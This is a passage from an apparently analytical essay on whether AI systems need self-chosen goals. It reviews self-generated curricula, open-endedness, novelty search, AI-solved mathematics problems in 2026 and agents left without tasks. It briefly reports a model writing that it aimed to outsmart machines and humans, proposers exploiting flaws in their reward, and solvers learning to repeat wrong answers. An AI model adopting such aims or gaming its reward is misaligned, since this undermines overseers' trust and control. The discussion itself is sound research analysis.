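Gaven and colleagues tested learning progress on a much longer list of goals. Their system, MAGELLAN, trained a small language model in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water and feed animals. To grow a carnivore such as a lion, the agent must first produce a plant and then a herbivore. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the agent needed, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

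MAGELLAN learns to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal, because testing the agent regularly on every goal would have taken far too long. It estimates progress by comparing its current prediction with the one it would have made earlier. Because it uses a language model to represent the goals, practising one goal also changes its predictions for goals with similar meanings. If the agent learns to grow one kind of plant, MAGELLAN can infer that the agent is probably getting better at growing others.

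In 500,000 attempts, the agent using MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents that picked goals at random did not, nor did agents that tracked progress on each goal separately, which never mastered carnivores. So an agent can acquire a broader set of skills if it directs its own practice, at least when most of the available goals are useless to it.

Another agent learned faster than MAGELLAN by tracking its progress within groups of goals that experts had defined. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which made them easy to avoid. MAGELLAN also did not evaluate whether a goal, such as growing lions, was worthwhile. The researchers supplied all the goals and defined success as average performance across them.

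### Systems that write their own exercises

A language model can write new exercises as well as choose from a list. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to write short programming exercises and to solve them. In some exercises, the model must predict what a program will output for a given input. In others, it must find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs each program to check that the exercise makes sense and to mark the answer. The researchers supplied no exercises apart from one trivial program that returns whatever it receives.

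The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, p:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer earns nothing for an exercise that the solver always or never gets right. It earns the most for exercises that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty. An exercise solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one solved half the time earns 0.5.

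The table compares the resulting model with others trained on exercises that people wrote or selected. All the models are variants of the same seven-billion-parameter language model, and the scores are average percentages on standard tests.

| Model | Human-curated exercises | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model before this training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
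| CodeR1 (trained on coding) | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (trained on mathematics) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero (trained on both) | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero had the best overall score. It practised only on programs, yet its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 points for models trained on human-curated coding exercises. This is good evidence that a system can become more broadly competent by practising on exercises it sets itself.

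Absolute Zero is weaker evidence that a system must learn to choose its exercises well. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and gave the proposer no reward for writing good exercises. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Allowing only one of the three types of exercise lowered it more, to 43.3. The variety the designers built in therefore mattered more than the proposer's training. Human-curated data also remained competitive. With Llama, a different language model, Absolute Zero raised the score by 3.2 points, while a method that used human data raised it by 4.5.

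The Llama version once wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight. Nobody had given the model that aim, but the sentence doesn't show that the model had adopted it. There was also no sign that it improved the model's work.

### The successors of 2026

Later systems have extended this method to other kinds of work. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero's proposer writes mathematical questions and earns a reward when the solver is uncertain, with a penalty for repetition. Agent0 does something similar for tasks that require tools. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) describes a proposer that explores an environment and chains subtasks into long tasks. The solver attempts each task eight times to measure its difficulty. As the solver improves, old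 tasks become too easy and the proposer has to explore further.

The designers of these systems still decide what makes an exercise good. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer gets a higher reward if training on its exercise would change the solver in the same direction as training on a fixed set of outside problems. Those problems therefore define the purpose of the exercises. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), observes that recent methods generally reduce their reliance on one source of human design at a time. For instance, a model may generate its own tasks while the environment stays fixed.

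Systems that train on exercises they generate themselves often stop improving or get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that this can happen after only a few rounds, and argues that these systems need to seek outside information. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes these failures to proposers, the components that generate the exercises, exploiting flaws in their reward.

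In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that a simple filter could determine whether training improved a model or made it worse. Their model wrote Python programs and predicted their output. The filter admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The model predicted 14% of outputs correctly before training and between 67% and 71% after training with the filter. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

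The collapse had two causes. Some solvers earned their reward by giving the same answer on repeated attempts, and they learned to repeat wrong answers. Others earned it only for correct answers, but the proposer filled their training with programs whose output varied from one run to the next, so there was no stable answer to learn. With the filter in place, even the solvers rewarded for agreement improved.

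The filter removed exercises that had no definite answer and didn't favour one subject over another, so this result doesn't prove that a system needs people to restrict its goals. The filter also wasn't always necessary. When Pu and colleagues used a simpler programming language in which every program gave one definite output, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level without it. A system that sets its own exercises needs some way to find out when it is wrong, and its environment can sometimes provide one.

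### Choosing without a rule for choosing

All these systems use a formula to decide which goals or exercises are worth trying. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied what language models choose without one. In their game, a player picks one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe. Some recipes help with working out others. After 144 free choices, the player faces a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. A player who finds one recipe and keeps repeating it will seem successful before the test but be unprepared for it.

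The 175 human players explored gradually and differed considerably from one another. Most of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step or to imagine being a student in the experiment helped only a little. So a system can be good at many assigned tasks and still be poor at choosing what to learn. This is a real gap in competence, but it concerns choosing instrumental goals, and better training might close it.

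More recent models did better in a less structured setting. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of a coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Each had thirty hours and no assigned task. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, and the agents learned only by writing notes to themselves. They built towers, invented sports, drew pictures with the blocks and tested how objects moved.

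Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen copies that had never seen the island. When the task was to put objects on the island's highest point, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects there and the newcomers placed 3.5. When the task was to build towers five blocks high, eight experienced agents and two newcomers built more than two. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

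Much of the advantage comes from the notes. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks, and one agent that had discovered this built a median of six towers. When the researchers deleted every mention of the technique from its notes, it built two. Six agents also found that they could throw a block much higher in mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

Freedom to choose goals didn't make every agent more versatile. One spent most of its thirty hours arranging blocks into anchors, butterflies and other shapes. It never learned to jump onto a platform and couldn't do so in the tests. Another had formed the belief that it should build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them, and it improved when the researchers deleted this belief.

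The experiment can't show whether the agents gained from choosing their activities or simply from spending thirty hours on the island. To separate the two, the researchers would need a third group that spent the same time on assigned exercises. The researchers had also given the agents a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning, so the agents may have been following instructions even when they bowled.

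### Lower goals and final goals

These results are good evidence that a system can learn a wider range of skills if it sets some of its own lower goals. MAGELLAN mastered goals that agents that chose goals at random did not, and Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by writing exercises about programs. A system that waited for people to choose its every subgoal would probably learn less, but few alignment researchers want such a system. The charity, for example, would be happy for its assistant to set itself practice problems in immunology if this brought the vaccine closer.

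None of the experiments shows a benefit from a final goal that the system chose for itself. MAGELLAN can't replace learning progress with another criterion for picking goals, and Absolute Zero can't adopt a preference for writing easy exercises. Singh and colleagues varied what their creatures valued for its own sake and found that it made a large difference, but the researchers used a search to select those values. The island agents come closest, because nobody scored their activities at the time, but the measured benefit was better performance on tasks that the researchers set afterwards.

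Researchers could test for such a benefit by giving two agents the same curiosity and the same goals, but letting only one rewrite its rule for deciding what is worth pursuing. Deutsch would presumably expect that agent to do better on unfamiliar tasks. But it might do worse, because it could stop valuing progress and settle for something it can already do.

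## Whether endless discovery needs self-chosen goals

The agents in these experiments mostly practised skills that somebody could already test. Discovery is harder to plan because nobody can list beforehand what there is to find. A very intelligent system that has to keep discovering things indefinitely might need goals that change with what it finds.

Researchers call a system open-ended if it never stops producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution and human technology are the usual examples. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI able to do a wide range of tasks better than any human must be open-ended, because people build up knowledge through endless invention and a system that surpassed them would have to do the same. They doubt that training on ever larger fixed datasets would be enough.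 Like Deutsch, whom they cite, they expect such a system to create, refute and improve explanations. But their definition of open-endedness doesn't mention the system's objectives.

### New but learnable

In the definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later artifact, number T. The observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and the expected error is E[ℓ(t, T)].

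The system is novel if:

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be a harder artifact to predict further ahead. The system is learnable if:

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is learnable if seeing more of its earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict.

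Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. If she read the malaria laboratory's reports in order, her errors might look like this.

| Reports read so far | Error on report 4 | Error on report 5 | Error on report 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The errors grow from left to right, so the reports are novel, and shrink from top to bottom, so they are learnable.

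The noisy television that can trap a curious agent shows why novelty and learnability are both necessary. If the screen displays uniform random noise, the observer eventually learns that every pattern is equally likely. After that, no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so the television is not novel. If someone keeps changing to a channel with a different, arbitrary kind of noise, each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the television is not learnable.

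### Who is watching

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be both novel and learnable to a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could never learn from it, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues care most about human observers because they want AI to produce things that people value. This complicates their thesis, because a superintelligence whose work became too difficult for any human to follow would no longer be open-ended for us, yet it would be no less intelligent. The thesis is more plausible if the observer can be another AI, or the system itself.

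Hughes and colleagues allow a system to observe itself. For example, a person may have a series of sudden insights, each surprising at the time and helpful for the next. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, trained by playing against itself and learning from the surprises. A system can observe itself in this way without choosing its own ends. An observer's measure of error reflects what the observer considers worth learning, but designers can choose that measure, and AlphaGo's designers had already decided that it should learn to win at Go.

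The definition also requires the observer to fix the measure of error in advance, without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent more interesting ones and call the system open-ended. The definition does not specify who sets the system's goals, so the malaria laboratory could be open-ended even though the charity chose the vaccine. An assistant that freely chose to do nothing but sort test tubes by height would not be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues mention agents that set their own goals, but only as one possible route to open-endedness.

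### AlphaGo and AdA

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although its final goal never changed. Its artifacts are the strategies it developed in training. Expert players found these strategies surprising and could improve by studying them, but AlphaGo kept finding new ones that beat even people who had studied the old ones.

They also say that AlphaGo lacks generality, because playing Go against itself could not lead it to scientific discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. Freedom to give up the goal of winning would not have changed this, because AlphaGo would still have had nothing to study except a Go board.

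*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, another DeepMind agent, which learned a much wider range of tasks. AdA acts in a simulated world where objects combine, disappear or turn into other objects according to rules that it may have to discover. Each task's goal is a condition for the world to meet. AdA receives a description of the goal and gets a reward only when the world meets that condition.

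The developers combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make 25 billion tasks. An automatic procedure picked tasks at the edge of AdA's ability, which worked much better than picking them at random. On 30 new tasks designed by people, AdA improved with repeated attempts about as quickly as human players.

According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA was open-ended for about a month of training, after which its new abilities became less surprising. They attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the limited size of its neural network. Letting AdA choose among its existing goals would not have removed either limit.

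Inventing new tasks might have helped with the first. POET, an earlier system, evolves new terrains alongside the agents that learn to cross them. It sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another, and its agents have learned to cross terrains that direct training could not teach. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau too, once its agents can cross every terrain its designers' format allows.

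"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" treats generality and open-endedness as separate properties. It classes language models trained on a fixed set of data as general but not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the data would find nothing new in the output. So even if open-endedness did require self-chosen goals, the paper's argument would apply to superhuman intelligence and not to general intelligence as such.

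### Endless learning from a fixed reward

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. Their own definition starts from a reward that somebody has specified. For any level of reward ρ, they define

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), where action A has an expected reward of at least ρ

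Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the amount of information about those facts used to choose the action. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards while the information needed to earn them grows in proportion to time.

Most standard problems fail this test. For example, an agent choosing among ten levers never needs more information than it takes to identify one of them. Zhu and Van Roy therefore built a problem that passes, in which an agent in effect faces an endless row of switches. At each step it turns on as many as it likes and receives the sum of their values, plus random noise. The values follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on, and the agent has to find out which.

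An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits of information, one for each switch. A standard method that considers every switch at once turns on so many bad ones that its expected reward falls without limit. But an agent that starts with a few switches and gradually considers more can keep learning useful things forever.

This agent's final goal is always to get more reward, so endless learning under a fixed goal is at least mathematically possible. Whether it is practical depends on how much the world resembles an endless row of switches. The agent also needs a schedule for when to consider more switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a suitable schedule exists, but admit that having to prescribe it could make such agents fragile in practice. An agent that worked out its own schedule would be more useful and would still have the same final goal.

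### Finding the exit without looking for it

Lehman and Stanley argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that pursuing an objective can prevent an agent from reaching it. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, a person has to push their fingers together, which at first looks like the opposite of progress.

Lehman and Stanley work with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a population of candidate solutions and breed from those with the highest scores. The score normally measures how close a candidate comes to the objective. In novelty search, it measures only how much the candidate's behaviour differs from what others have done:

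ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones, and dist is the difference between two behaviours.

In their main experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. They defined a robot's behaviour as where it ended up, and the difference between two robots as the squared distance between their end points. If k were 3 and the nearest robots had stopped 1, 2 and 4 units away, for example, the score would be (1 + 4 + 16)/3 = 7. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit and another that scored them at random. The table shows how many of 40 attempts produced a robot that reached the exit.

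| What the score rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The hard maze had dead ends near the exit, and robots that scored well for closeness gathered there. Novelty search soon stopped rewarding robots for ending up in the same dead ends, so the population spread out and one found the exit. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that covered an average of 4.0 metres, compared with 2.9 metres for those rewarded for distance.

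These results show that closeness to a goal can be a bad measure of progress, but not that having a goal is bad. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) points out that the distance to the exit doesn't account for the walls. A score based on the length of the remaining route through the maze would probably have led the robots around the dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley could reply that nobody knows in advance which steps will lead to a scientific discovery. They argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its score gives about which steps lead to it. Stanley's example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by repeatedly picking ones they like. One series of choices produced a picture of a skull. An algorithm that rewarded resemblance to that picture got terrible results even after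 30,000 generations, because the skull's ancestors looked nothing like a skull. People had picked them because they found them interesting for other reasons.

### Abandoning an objective and choosing one

Novelty search still has an objective, which is novelty. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes it as effectively a standard evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The robots being evolved don't choose that score. The SAFE algorithm evolves scoring functions along with solutions, but its designers have to decide how the scoring functions compete.

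Researchers also decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and their results depended heavily on it. When they defined a robot's behaviour as its distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, and only 11 of 40 attempts at the hard maze succeeded. When they removed two outer walls, robots could count as novel by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 attempts, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The researchers also have to check whether a robot has reached the exit, because novelty search would not stop on its own.

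The malaria assistant could use novelty search without changing its final goal. If the charity graded it every month on how close it was to a vaccine, it would have little reason to study how parasites evade the immune system, even if a vaccine depended on knowing this. It might ask the charity for a year without grades to investigate whatever seemed most unfamiliar. It would still be exploring for the sake of a vaccine, even though it wouldn't judge each experiment by whether it brought one closer.

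### Who decides what is interesting

Language models have given open-ended systems a new way to decide what is worth exploring. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) explains that some agents use a language model to choose which problem to learn next or to judge which of their own research ideas are good. The model's standard for what is interesting comes largely from human writing. Other systems use a simple formula, such as the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement.

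Gangloff tested such standards against the theorems that contributors to Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, had listed as main results. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same field, the proof-to-statement ratio ranked the listed one higher 69% of the time. The figure was 76% for a language model shown only the statements and 78% for a combination of features of the theorems and their proofs. Much the same combination also predicted which theorems people had named or put on lists of important results. So a system can learn much about what interests mathematicians without having interests of its own.

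In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) rank AI systems partly by who supplies their standard of success. AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms by repeatedly modifying and testing programs, uses a fixed test supplied from outside. The AI Scientist searches more widely, across research ideas, experiments and drafts of papers, but people still supply the field and the criteria. A system at the top level would decide which gaps in its understanding to pursue and would revise its own standards. Cao and Yang don't think any current system clearly reaches this level. Gangloff similarly notes that AI's recent contributions to research mathematics all came from work toward fixed objectives.

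In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents produced artifacts that other agents could build on. Under some conditions, the agents produced more novelty but simpler artifacts, and the novelty did not accumulate. The researchers concluded that, in addition to novelty, an open-ended system must produce artifacts that last, influence later ones and grow more complex. These standards came from the researchers, not the agents.

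Other researchers want the system to contain its own standard. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring progress by how few reusable building blocks a system needs and how much it can make from them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats something as interesting if it is likely to help a system find shorter descriptions of its data later. It also argues that true open-endedness requires a fully autonomous cycle of generating problems and learning from them. A system built on either proposal might not need a human judge, but its designers would still have chosen the rule it used to judge.

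### Ideas that nobody can judge yet

Cao and Yang offer a better reason to let a system revise its standards, which they call the verifier gap. A new concept can make it possible to ask new questions, so the old standards may not capture its value. The value of the concept of entropy, for example, became clear largely through later theories and technologies. A system that kept only ideas that scored well by its current standards might have discarded it.

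Gangloff's results give this some support. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not help predict whether mathematicians would single it out. Later use did help for definitions, which introduce new concepts. It ranked a main definition above another one 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the features available when someone wrote the definition and 50% for guessing.

This is a good reason for a system not to judge new concepts too early, but it doesn't show that the system must choose its final goal. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. The malaria assistant might invent a new way to classify immune responses, keep it for several years, and then check whether it had helped with the vaccine. Cao and Yang propose populations of agents that keep apparently useless ideas until a use appears, and the charity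 could set up such a population itself.

An assistant whose only goal was the vaccine would still discard a concept that turned out to be useful only for astronomy. But the charity could give it a broader goal, such as adding to human knowledge.

It might be hard to keep the assistant working towards that goal. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Such systems become less predictable by design, and one that explored all of mathematics might get stuck on obscure theorems. They want safety researchers to work on this problem.

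## What AI systems with given goals had achieved by late 2026, and what they do unasked

Mathematics is a good place to test whether an AI system is worse at discovery when people set its goals, because mathematical discoveries are hard to make and a computer can check them. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved many of the most famous open problems in mathematics, mostly working on questions that people had picked for them.

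### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or might develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

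On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem that the agents worked on. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other questions. They decided which groups of agents would try to prove that flows stay smooth and which would try to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents soon solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, and the staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved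 agents to it from the other problems. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the rest. The agents worked out how to solve the problem, sending 2.7 million messages in the process.

The staff had commercial as well as mathematical reasons for their choice. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, thinks OpenAI saw a chance to demonstrate its latest model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". But other people had decided long before that the question was important. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important yet by an AI model, partly because mathematicians had wanted one for about 90 years.

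The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted it.

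Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on this problem. He found the setting for combining two different ideas, and Claude then overtook him. One of its suggestions was to repeat a central construction √X times for a sum of length X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that the human usually "frames the question and steers" while AI agents propose strategies, try them and abandon dead ends.

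Pagel also thinks the truth of the hypothesis is almost the least interesting thing about the proof, since hardly anyone doubted it. The proof probably contains new connections between branches of mathematics, but no human has read all 17 million lines, and somebody will have to decide which connections are worth understanding.

### Four thousand questions

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip of the region where they might have been. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider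 normal at the frontier of mathematics.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent and took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, so people contributed very little to them after choosing the question.

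Mathematicians soon assessed the answers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the result about the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called the solutions to two other problems "deeply creative". He recognised one of his favourite tricks in both, though the problems seemed to him as far apart as they could be.

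djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems instead and counted 13 solutions in 2026, all involving AI, compared with about three a year over the previous decade. Both methods can count only questions that people had already asked. An AI that posed a brilliant new question and answered it the same afternoon would have added nothing to either total.

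### What this does to the competence reading

The results of 2026 refute a strong version of the competence reading, which holds that a system working on somebody else's question cannot make deep discoveries. They also meet the condition Deutsch set for admitting he was wrong about chatbots, and they are strong evidence against the biologists' claim that no algorithm could have mathematical insight.

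The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence for this than the theorem an agent produced three hours after receiving a single prompt. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis himself and had cared about it for years, so a critic could say that he made the free choice and Claude supplied the technique. That objection is harder to make about the agent.

A weaker claim may still be true, namely that a system free to choose its own problems would do even better. Nobody has built two equally capable systems that differ only in that freedom. The model's failure on about nine-tenths of its problems doesn't clearly support the weaker claim. A freer system could have switched from a hopeless problem to a better one, but mathematicians had that freedom too, and all 4,000 problems were still open when OpenAI posed them.

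Perhaps the hard part of research is finding the question. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two models of progress. In the "checklist" model, progress means solving problems from a list that people drew up fairly recently. In the "generative encounter" model, mathematics is open-ended and develops together with human purposes and experience. Almost everything AI achieved in 2026 was on the checklist. Anyone who prefers the second model can accept every one of these proofs and still think the systems have done only part of what mathematicians do.

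### Deciding what mathematics is for

The Princeton theorist Mark Braverman thinks that people should keep choosing which questions to pursue. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that until recently, someone who proved a hard theorem rarely had to worry about whether it mattered, because its difficulty and its place in an established programme mostly ensured that it did. Now that machines produce proofs easily, mathematicians have to decide openly which questions are worth asking. Braverman therefore wants them to ask "What do I will to happen?" instead of asking what will happen to mathematics.

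Braverman's main reason is that theorems get their importance from the value people give them, not from a property that anyone could discover. All true theorems are equally true, and most have no direct use. He says that if someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed within hours, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating. Mathematicians can likewise change what they reward. Braverman allows that AI may help to propose and evaluate questions, but he says that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

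That is true in the way that nobody else can decide what I find funny, and it would remain true however capable AI became, so it doesn't show that an AI can't choose questions. An AI might decide what mattered to it, and mathematicians could take an interest or not. Braverman's view of value also counts against the competence reading. If there are no facts about which theorems matter, an AI that leaves the choice to people isn't making a mistake.

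Some judgements about mathematics can turn out wrong, though. Saying that a question will open up a new field is a prediction, and predicting well is a skill. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and prioritise questions even if AI becomes far better at answering them, but add that AI may eventually be better at formulating and prioritising them too.

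Even stating a question can take judgement. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. When the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website, he had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). An AI doing this work would still be pursuing Erdős's goals. Researchers could test its judgement by giving it vague problems and asking specialists to assess the versions it produced.

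The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release partly because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was unimpressed, and imagined G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had sent him pages of strange new identities. The comparison is a little unfair to the Association, since Ramanujan found his identities because they fascinated him, while OpenAI's model worked from a list of problems. But these were mathematicians' own open problems, so in a sense they had asked for the work, though not from OpenAI.

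### Cases in which AI picked the question

AI systems sometimes choose what to work on. The website TheoremDB offers a prompt that tells ChatGPT to choose a promising open problem from the site's directory and make a serious attempt at it. The prompt also explains what to look for, such as a concrete gap in earlier work, and tells the model to get the user's approval before saving anything. ChatGPT picks the problem, but only because someone asked it to, and it uses criteria it was given, much like a laboratory robot whose designer has told it to favour goals on which it is making progress.

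ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) gives AI more influence over which problems count as important. Language models compare problems two at a time, and a statistical model turns their judgments into a ranking. OpenAI's October results covered 90 of the 500, so in those cases an AI proved the result and other AIs judged that it mattered. But the criteria include how famous a problem is among scholars, so the ranking partly reflects what mathematicians already think.

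A better example would be an AI that asked a question nobody had thought of, pursued it without instructions, and got mathematicians interested in the answer. None of the results described here began that way. Pagel reports that even the candidate theory of quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted on 25 November came from months of close work between him and GPT-6 Astra. Even if the theory holds up, Altman's test would still require an explanation of why the model decided to work on gravity, and it was probably Chandrasekaran who chose the problem.

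People also remain closely involved in AI research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This figure is a better measure of weak autonomy than of who chooses the goals. An engineer who corrects a badly written function has contributed to the change without giving the AI a new goal. And an AI that made one of the other 12% of changes alone may only have been finishing a job that an engineer had assigned.

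### Agents with nothing to do

Researchers can see what a system would choose for itself by not giving it tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents built on six leading language models in a continuous loop with no assignment. The agents could remember what they had done and respond to their own earlier thoughts.

In each of 18 runs, the agents followed one of three patterns. Some started projects and worked on them over many cycles, some designed and ran tests of their own thinking, and others wrote increasingly abstract reflections on what kind of thing they were. Some models followed the same pattern in every run.

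The projects are the best evidence of goal-setting, because nobody had suggested them. But the loop kept prompting the agent to continue, and a language model prompted to continue will produce something. The choices also look less free because the runs were so similar. We might call it a passion if a colleague spent every free afternoon on the nature of her own existence, but if thousands of copies of her did the same, we would want to know what had happened in their training.

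The island experiment of Cloos and colleagues is a 2026 successor to this work. Its agents were more varied, perhaps because they had a world to act on as well as their own thoughts.

A more revealing test would make the AI give something up to continue an activity. Suppose the malaria assistant had a free week and a small budget, and began to classify beetles. The charity could offer it more computing time if it switched to moths. An assistant that only needed something to do would presumably switch, while one that had come to care about beetles might refuse. A refusal still would not show how the assistant had come to care about them.

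### Preferences nobody specified

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models want by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers measuring how much a model values each outcome, that would explain its choices. In their statistical model, the probability that an AI prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

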